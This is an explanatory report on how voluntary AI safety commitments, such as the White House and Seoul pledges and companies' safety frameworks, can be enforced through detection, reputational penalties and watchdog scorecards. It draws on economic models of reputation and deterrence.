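# Enforcing Voluntary AI Commitments: Detection, Reputational Penalties and the Limits of Self-Reporting

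## What is a voluntary AI commitment, and what would it take to enforce one?

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its conduct without being required to by law. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test those models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in extreme cases, not build a model. A company does not face a fine just for breaking such a promise. Any enforcement therefore depends on other people finding out and reacting. Customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, employees may resign, and officials may write a law.

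Companies have made these promises to governments, to one another in industry accords, and to the public at large in policies of their own.

### Pledges to governments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple signed a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

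The signatories promised to have testers attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. They would reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research societal risks such as bias and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

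Some of the commitments are firm, such as the promise in the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Others fit some signatories badly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives the example of companies that promised to secure model weights although they largely do not develop models. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but nobody had the job of checking compliance in the meantime. The same study calls this a key design flaw because the public had no way to learn what the companies had done. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), found no enforcement or compliance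 terms in the announcement.

The second large pledge came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments opened a summit in Seoul by announcing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined in February 2025.

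| Pledge | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Nine White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) and seven others (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, xAI, Zhipu AI, Technology Innovation Institute) |
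| Seoul | February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, is narrower than the White House list but commits companies to more. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. It was to publish all this in a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris in February 2025. The pledge has no end date, and companies may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. They also promised to be transparent about how they carry out the pledge, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information. They undertook to explain "how, if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing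 whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that none of them do. Like the White House, the two governments appointed no monitor and set no penalty.

### Industry accords and companies' own frameworks

In an industry accord, companies make a promise jointly, with no government as a party. The best-known AI example dates from 16 February 2024, in a year when more than 40 countries were due to vote. According to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), twenty technology companies pledged at the Munich Security Conference to take "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated content that deceives voters. The Criminal Law Library Blog's *AI Elections Accord* lists attaching signals of origin to such content "where appropriate and technically feasible" as one of their goals. The Brennan Center, a law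 and policy institute in New York, judged the accord's eight pledges "entirely unenforceable" and found that they included no way to measure progress.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its AI models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most work in roughly the same way. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help making a biological weapon. It describes the level at which that ability would require stronger protection and tests its models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company must tighten security and add safeguards before release, and if it can't,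 it stops. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for amending the framework in all twelve.

The wording of commitments varies widely. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of that first framework, includes the sentence "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months."

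A framework is a company's promise about how it will treat its models in general, while a system card (some companies say model card) is the document it publishes with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's cards cover the model's performance, known limitations, safety evaluation and red-teaming results, and some information about training. An outsider would therefore look first at the system card, which is a self-report, to check whether a company had done the testing its framework promised.

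### Four steps of enforcement

Without a court or a regulator, enforcement needs four things:

1. a promise precise enough to break;
2. someone who detects the breach;
3. someone whose judgement of it other people believe;
4. someone able and willing to make the company pay for it, in money, custom, staff or political goodwill.

Monitoring cannot make up for a vaguely drafted commitment. Under the seventh White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. If a signatory dismissed half of that team, reporters might well learn of the layoffs, but they could not establish that the layoffs were a breach. The company could reply that the remaining staff have better tools and more authority than before, and nothing in the clause rules that out. Whether the company had broken its promise would be a matter of opinion,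 so a customer or senator who wanted to punish it would have no settled breach to punish.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is much easier to check. It specifies a document, a subject and a deadline, and anyone can check online whether a company has complied. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

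Even here, compliance is harder to judge. The Midas Project, a watchdog (an outside group that checks companies against their promises without their cooperation), ran its own tracker. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, announced in February 2025 that most signatories had failed to meet every component of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which METR counts as companies with a framework. The two verdicts are compatible, because METR records whether a document exists and expressly declines to endorse its contents, whereas The Midas Project measured companies against the whole pledge. But a reader who sees both lists could easily conclude that the experts disagree, and a company under criticism can cite the more favourable one.

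The fourth step is the weakest. The governments that had obtained the pledge were the obvious candidates to impose a penalty, but there was already some reason to doubt that they would. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their systems to British testers before release. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), cited a Politico report that three of the four had not done so by late April 2024. It asked the responsible British department whether voluntary pledges were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted legal powers instead. In remarks quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they called safety assessments "meaningless without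 the necessary enforcement powers" to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Voluntary commitments also get little public attention. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the time of the summit, complained that almost no one looked at what companies' safety documents actually contained or whether the companies followed them. Public discussion was mostly about which companies had a plan. Under these conditions, a breach can go unnoticed for a long time, even when the evidence is public.

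### Breach, revision, narrow reading and quiet lapse

A promise can fail in four ways, and critics often call all of them "breaking" it.

A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment while the commitment is in force. For example, an original Seoul signatory that had published nothing when the Paris summit opened was in breach.

When a company revises a commitment, conduct that would have breached the old version may no longer be a breach. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and July 2026. The largest change came in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance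 of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was less firm than many people thought, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They came to prefer an open revision to a promise that the company would not have kept. They also report that the revision led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments.

Revisions are not always so visible. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which are tiers of safeguards, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, objected that the fourth level still lacked the detail the company had promised. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had replaced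 it. By the company's account, then, it had revised the commitment, not breached it. Few readers would have noticed the revision, because the main version history did not flag the dropped promise, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did.

Companies can evade a commitment without abandoning it by reading it narrowly, and the 2023 pledge leaves plenty of room for this. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July version, in which commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted three days later that this excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every leading model released since then. If it refers to the day of a model's release,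 a company that trails its rivals could keep releasing models without ever having to report on them. The September version closes that loophole by comparing a new model with the same company's most advanced one, but it would still exclude a cheaper, slightly weaker model, even if that model reached far more users.

A quiet lapse occurs when a company stops treating a commitment as binding without announcing it. This is the hardest failure to establish from outside. In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed several of the 2023 White House commitments from its website, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported. The removal looked like a lapse, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes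 Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A deleted web page and a reassurance are both weak evidence of a company's conduct. The pledge's expiry clause does not help much either, because it does not specify who decides when a regulation covers "substantially the same issues", or whether a single state's law would count.

### Why companies sign, and why a bare promise can still matter

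Reputation is the most obvious motive for signing. The White House text describes red-teaming as essential for successful products and for "ensuring public confidence in AI". A company gains that confidence when it signs, long before anyone can check what it did, which is why The Midas Project warned in its release of companies that profit from safety promises without following through.

Companies also sign to shape the rules that may later bind them. When OpenAI joined the 2023 pledge, its head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, presented it as a contribution of "specific and concrete practices" to a debate about new laws. This seems to have worked, at least in that lawmakers borrowed the companies' designs. Williams and Freund describe safety frameworks as a foundation for later legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

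Rivals also affect a company's willingness to adopt safeguards. Safeguards take time and money, and a company will accept that burden more readily if it expects its competitors to bear it too. A joint pledge offers some assurance of that, but not much without a monitor. Anthropic's 2026 revision shows that the same concern can also lead a company to ease its commitments. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

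A promise without penalties can still change what a company does. A deadline gives people something to prepare for. Days before the Paris summit, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report that no law required. According to METR, ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had a framework by the end of 2025. It is difficult to say how much of this the pledge caused, because Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul, and by 2025 legislators were starting to require similar documents.

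Public promises also affect decisions inside a company. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it says "are not hard commitments", but it expects them to act as a "forcing function". Once a target is public, the staff responsible for it can make a stronger case for time and money that would otherwise go to commercial projects. This is the company's own account, but the mechanism is plausible, and the only outside punishment it requires is the embarrassment of missing the target.

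A promise can change a company's conduct in unintended ways. Williams and Freund relay another argument for the 2026 revision: under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that finding. If the company that makes a promise also runs the tests, a stricter promise strengthens this incentive.

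## When can fear of losing its reputation keep a company to its word?

A company that breaks a promise no court will enforce may still lose business over it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of that loss is enough to make a company keep its promises.

Klein and Leffler considered a firm that sells something whose quality buyers can't judge until they have paid for it. The firm can deliver what it promised, or deliver something cheaper and keep the savings. To isolate the effect of reputation, they assumed that no court would intervene and that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that if the firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next purchase, and nobody trusts the firm's promises of quality again.

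Losing customers hurts a firm only if it makes a profit on them. Under perfect competition, price equals cost, so the firm gives up nothing when its future sales stop, but it can profit today by cheating. Customers who understand this will not believe the firm's promise and will pay only for the quality they can verify in advance. For the promise to hold, the price must exceed the costs that the firm could recover by leaving the business, and the gap must be large enough that future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour.

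Suppose a company earns $100 million a year above its recoverable costs and expects to do so forever. At an interest rate of 5%, those earnings are worth $2 billion today ($100 million divided by 0.05). If cheating would certainly end them, the company will keep its word whenever it would gain less than $2 billion by cheating.

Money that a firm has spent on building its reputation has a similar effect, because the firm cannot recover it if customers leave. Klein and Leffler used this to explain why firms pay celebrities to appear in advertisements that contain no information about the product. The expense shows customers that the firm is counting on years of profitable sales and so has a lot to lose.

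### When the audience hears only accusations

People outside an AI company rarely learn for certain that it broke a promise. At best they read an accusation by a watchdog, a journalist or a former employee, and the accusation may be wrong. Whether the company keeps its word then depends on five quantities:

- G is what the company gains by breaking the promise.
- L is what it loses if its audience (customers, investors, staff or officials) turns away.
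- a is the chance that the audience notices an accusation and acts on it.
- q_b is the chance of an accusation if the company broke its promise.
- q_k is the chance of an accusation if the company kept it, which would be a false alarm.

A company that breaks its promise gains G and faces an expected loss of a × q_b × L. A company that keeps its promise forgoes G but still faces an expected loss of a × q_k × L, because someone may accuse it anyway. Keeping the promise is at least as profitable as breaking it when

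−a q_k L ≥ G − a q_b L,

which rearranges to

a(q_b − q_k)L ≥ G.

In Klein and Leffler's case, a and q_b are both 1 and q_k is 0, so the condition reduces to L ≥ G. In every other case the company discounts L, often heavily. Deterrence depends on how much a breach raises the company's chance of being in trouble. If watchdogs accused honest and dishonest companies at the same rate, the company would have no reason to keep its word, however large L was.

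A hypothetical company would gain $100 million by skipping tests it had promised to run, and would lose $2 billion if its audience turned away from it. In this example, watchdogs catch 60% of breaches (q_b = 0.6). These figures are invented to illustrate how sensitive the result is.

| Chance that the audience acts (a) | Chance of a false alarm (q_k) | Expected extra loss from breaking | More profitable choice |
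|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | $60 million | Break |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $110 million | Keep |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | $55 million | Break |

Cutting false alarms from 30% to 5% leads the company to keep its commitment, even though the watchdogs catch no more breaches than before. If the audience's attention is then halved, the company goes back to breaking its commitment.

Economists who study crime use a condition of the same form. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) model a person who weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment, when courts can make mistakes. If the person cares only about expected payoffs, wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions weaken deterrence equally. In their laboratory experiments, participants could steal from one another under different error rates. Both errors weakened deterrence, but wrongful convictions weakened it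 more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so participants seem to have been responding to incentives rather than to injustice. The results suggest that people notice when obeying the rules fails to protect them, though stealing in a laboratory game is very different from a company's decision to break a commitment.

Rizzolli and Stanca also report Lando's objection that convicting the wrong person for a real crime does not weaken deterrence. A similar point applies to the table, which holds q_b at 0.6 while q_k rises. A careless watchdog that accuses every company more often would raise both, and the gap between them might barely change. More false alarms reduce the direct incentive to keep a promise only if they fall mainly on companies that kept theirs.

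A court has an advantage over an angry public because it can set the size of the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard rule: if an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, a fine of $4,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. Nobody sets the reputational loss, L, which depends on how much the company has at stake with people who care about the breach and does not grow when breaches become harder to detect.

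### How much an accusation proves

False alarms also affect a, the chance that anyone acts. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accused company is guilty. Suppose 20 of 100 companies break their promises, and watchdogs accuse 12 of those 20. If q_k is 0.3, they also accuse 24 of the 80 companies that kept their word, so only 12 of the 36 accused companies, or one in three, are guilty. If q_k is 0.05, they wrongly accuse just 4 companies, so 12 of the 16 accused, or 75%, are guilty.

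When two out of three accusations are false, a sensible customer may well wait for better evidence. If customers act only when a breach is more likely than not, a falls to zero, and so does the $60 million in the first row of the table. The careless watchdog therefore does damage even if it accuses everyone more often.

Accusations also become less believable as more companies keep their promises, and if all of them did, any accusation would be false. Suppose 5 companies in 100 break their promises, while q_b stays at 0.6 and q_k at 0.05. On average, watchdogs will accuse 3 guilty companies and nearly 5 innocent ones, so an accusation has about a 39% chance of being right.

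### Punishing companies that kept their promises

An audience in that position seems to have no reason to punish anyone. But if companies know it won't punish them, they have no reason to keep their promises. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same problem in cartels.

The firms in their model have agreed to restrict output and keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then resume the agreement.

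In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every firm can work out that a low price was caused by low demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, every firm could overproduce without risk and would do so. The agreement survives only if the profit from producing a little more exactly equals the added risk of a price war multiplied by the firm's loss in one. This is the keep-or-break condition again, applied to small amounts of cheating. Green and Porter thought that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. With numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

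An audience that wants to deter broken promises may likewise have to act on evidence that falls short of proof, and may therefore punish honest companies. In the running example, suppose the audience's reaction is just strong enough to deter a breach worth $100 million. If q_k is 0.05, a company that keeps its word can expect to lose about $9 million to undeserved punishment. If q_k is 0.3, it can expect to lose $100 million, as much as it would have gained by cheating. A company that foresees this may prefer to promise nothing, or to make a promise too vague to support an accusation.

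Customers are in one respect worse placed than a cartel to punish a suspected breach. Once a price war has begun, each firm does best by joining in, because its rivals are already producing more. A customer has no similar incentive to give up a useful AI model over an unproven accusation, since one departure makes little difference to the company and the customer can hope that others will leave instead.

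### Why a good reputation wears away

In Green and Porter's model, the incentive to behave well can last indefinitely. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) has a less encouraging result about a different incentive, a company's wish to be seen as honest.

Cripps and colleagues model one long-lived player, here a company, and a succession of short-lived ones, here customers who each deal with it once. The company may be committed, and always keep its word, or opportunistic, and do whatever earns it the most. Customers don't know which type it is, and they see only noisy signals of its conduct. In the paper's example, the company earns 2 in each period if it keeps its promise and customers trust it, 3 if it breaks the promise while they still trust it, and 1 if it breaks the promise and they don't.

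An opportunistic company can behave well enough for a time to make customers think it is committed, and an earlier theorem by Fudenberg and Levine shows that a sufficiently patient company can earn an average of nearly 2 or more in this way. But once customers are confident about the company, one bad signal hardly changes their minds, because they put it down to chance. A small lapse then does the company almost no harm, so it allows itself one, and later another. Over a long enough record, though, bad signals turn up more often than they would for a committed company, and customers eventually realise that the company is opportunistic.

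Cripps and colleagues prove that an opportunistic company always loses its reputation eventually if the signals about its conduct are informative enough and keeping the promise is against its short-term interest. The reputation can last if keeping the promise serves that interest. It can also last if customers see every breach, because one lapse would then destroy it. This favors promises that outsiders can check directly, such as a deadline for publishing a safety framework, over promises about the quality of internal testing, where a reputation is much more likely to erode.

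The theorem does not specify how long the erosion takes, so a reputation might restrain a company for years before it fails. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations could last if something kept renewing customers' uncertainty about the company's type. A change of leadership might do this, because customers would no longer be sure what kind of company they were dealing with and the new managers would have a reason to prove themselves.

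### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

Few companies build the most capable models. With little competition, they can charge well above cost, which gives them the future profits that Klein and Leffler's argument requires. But limited competition also makes it harder for customers to punish a company by leaving. If the alternatives are much worse, or their makers face similar accusations, leaving achieves little and the penalty will be small. Many customers can at least leave quickly because they pay by the month or by use, and Klein and Leffler found that promises are easier to sustain when customers buy often.

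Some AI developers, such as Google and Microsoft, also sell many other products. Klein and Leffler point out that a diversified firm has more to lose if customers respond to one broken promise by abandoning all its products. But few people seem likely to stop using a company's email service because of a missing safety test.

The gain from breaking a promise may also be far larger than $100 million. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which careful development costs more and takes longer, and whoever finishes first wins a prize. In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 units, while the two developers share only about 400 units of ordinary revenue during the race. Cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. With that speed advantage,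 developers tend to cut corners when the chance of disaster is between roughly 33% and 78%, although both would do better if both were careful.

If skipping a safeguard raises a company's chance of winning a $50 billion market by one percentage point, G is $500 million. Under the keep-or-break condition, L would then have to exceed $9 billion for the company to keep its word, even with the lower rate of false alarms and a at 0.1.

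Han and colleagues do find that voluntary pledges can work in such a race. Developers in their model can promise to be careful on condition that their rival promises too, and a developer that breaks the agreement faces a sanction from its rival or from an outside institution. This result comes from a model and depends heavily on the form of the sanction, which slows the violator down. Losing its best researchers would probably slow an AI company, but losing customers would not necessarily do so if the company has plenty of investors' money to spend.

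A race may also shorten the period over which a company cares about its reputation. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no premium can keep it honest. The firm will cheat in the last period because it has no future sales to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality in that period, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the promise fails from the start. An uncertain end date can prevent this. Nobody knows when, or whether, the race to build advanced AI will be decided, so a complete failure of this kind is unlikely. Still, a company that expects a decisive change soon will give little weight to profits after it. If the company in the example counts on only five more years of earning $100 million, L falls from $2 billion to about $430 million, and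 the expected penalty for a breach falls from $110 million to $24 million. Fast growth has the opposite effect, since a company that expects many more customers has more future business to protect.

The assumption that the audience minds a breach fits AI worst. In Klein and Leffler's account, customers leave because the firm sold them something worse than it promised. But many AI safety commitments exist to prevent third-party harm, meaning harm to people who do not buy from, invest in or work for the company. A business that uses an AI model to write software does not get worse software because the developer skipped testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and it may get the model sooner and more cheaply.

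*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models the easier case, in which unsafe products harm the people who use them. Developers choose whether to build safely. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow a media outlet, either a reliable one that costs money or a free one whose recommendations are guesses. The payoffs imply the same keep-or-break condition, with *a* as the share of users who follow the reliable outlet. If that outlet is right 90% of the time and safety costs a developer a quarter of what it earns from a user, building safely pays only when at least 31% of users follow the outlet. If safety costs half of those earnings, the minimum share rises to about 63%.

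Users do not reliably stay that attentive. When most products are safe, paying for good information seems like a waste, so users stop and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then exploit them until good information becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from more than a million starting points, and in 38.6% of them it ended with developers building only unsafe products and users adopting none. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a related study, cites a similar finding about state regulation, that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were.

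Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society at large. When a company harms people other than its users, even a perfectly informed user may have no selfish reason to leave. Pressure on the company to keep its word would then have to come from customers who care about strangers, or from staff, investors and officials who have their own reasons to object.

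## What can outsiders find out without the company's help?

Outsiders can read what a company publishes, save copies to compare with later versions, check each new model against the company's promises, and test the products. Watchdogs and researchers use all of these methods, which work well for some commitments and hardly at all for others.

### Scoring public documents

The most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and gave one point if the evidence was sufficient and zero if it was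 not. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that companies could control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

The average score was 53% (52% in the published abstract). OpenAI scored highest with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

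| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Run an insider threat detection programme | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The indicator on insider threats shows how the scoring works. An employee with access to a model's weights could copy and sell them, so the signatories promised "a robust insider threat detection program" as protective as the one for their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point because its safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme. They gave Amazon zero, noting that they found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship model. Amazon may well have a programme that covers Nova, but it never promised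 to publish anything about one.

A zero therefore means that there is no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that it broke it. If customers or journalists treat zeros as breaches, they will wrongly accuse companies that kept their promises without publicising it. The point Anthropic received isn't conclusive either, because the company promised a *robust* programme and a line in a policy document shows only that it says it has one.

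A score of zero comes closest to showing a breach under the sixth commitment, because the companies promised to publish reports under it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reported safety evaluations for their flagship models. The other eleven did not necessarily break the commitment, because it covers only models more powerful than a stated benchmark. A company that had released no such model since signing did not have to report anything.

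The average score for weight security is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues report two different scores for Palantir. One passage lists it among the eleven companies with zero, but the score table gives it full marks. The average is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it scored 100%, in which case only ten companies have zero. Either way, most signatories published almost nothing on the subject.

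The study can't show that the pledge caused any of the conduct it recorded, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed or score similar companies that never signed. Their automated search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it had done months before the first signing in July. The first signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Companies also had their own reasons to do some of what they promised. All 16 described what their models could do, for example, which helps to sell them.

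### Grading companies against a standard

The Midas Project used a similar method in its Seoul tracker for the 2024 pledge. It assessed the 16 original signatories' progress on five components of the commitment, which were due on 10 February 2025. According to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

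A missing document means more here than in the White House study, because the Seoul signatories had promised to publish one. But the tracker also marked companies down for vague risk thresholds, and whether a threshold is too vague is a matter of judgement. Readers can't tell from a single letter grade which of the two problems a company had.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the index partly in the hope of "creating reputational pressure". The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their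 expertise. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six results to get an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D |
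| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. It fell to a C the following July when its score dropped by 0.03, and the panel's membership had changed slightly in between.

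More importantly, the index measures how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised nothing could get an F without breaking its word, and one that broke an ambitious promise could still outscore its rivals. Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns how well companies have kept the Seoul commitments. Another records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though none of them was obliged to endorse it.

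The index tracks changes in the companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The finding is based on the companies' published policies, so anyone can check it.

Other researchers grade only the text of the commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. These scores can help readers judge whether a framework is specific enough to be violated, but a company could score well and still ignore its framework.

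### Do the graders agree?

In the White House study, two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But there were only two possible scores, and about half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing at those rates would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team discussed the other 117 pairs until it settled on a score for each. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording. They published every score with its justification, so a company or critic can dispute any of them.

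Outsiders cannot make the same check on the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. It also lets the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, so two experts could agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently, and readers who see only the average would not know.

Comparing the three projects is more encouraging, because they roughly agree on which companies are best. Only four companies appear in both the White House study and the 2026 index. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI highest of the four, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta. The index has the same order except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, and the Seoul tracker also put Anthropic first. The graders agree much less about how good the best companies are. OpenAI, for example, received 83% in the White House study but only a C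 in the index.

The agreement on ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute took both its indicators for safety frameworks and the underlying evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates the frameworks. For technical safety research, it used a list compiled by AI Lab Watch, another watchdog. If a company published a misleading account of its safety work, it could mislead all of these graders.

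Even when graders agree on the facts, they can disagree about what counts as keeping a promise. A year after the first White House signing, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, assessed the companies' bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted his view that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues later gave all three companies the point for including AI systems in their bounties. The two verdicts are compatible, but a reader who saw only the point would not learn that, in Stein-Perlman's view, the companies had met the commitment only technically.

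### What companies say about their grades

Mistral, which came last in the 2026 index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises developers of open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its model weights, so businesses that use its models can add the safety controls they need. It argued that open models, which anyone can scrutinise, are a check on the power of a few companies that decide "behind closed doors" what is safe. The argument has some merit against indicators that assume a company controls how its model is used, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

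Companies can also object to the graders' own views. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. A customer or official who thinks such risks are exaggerated therefore has a reason to discount the grades, even if they are accurate.

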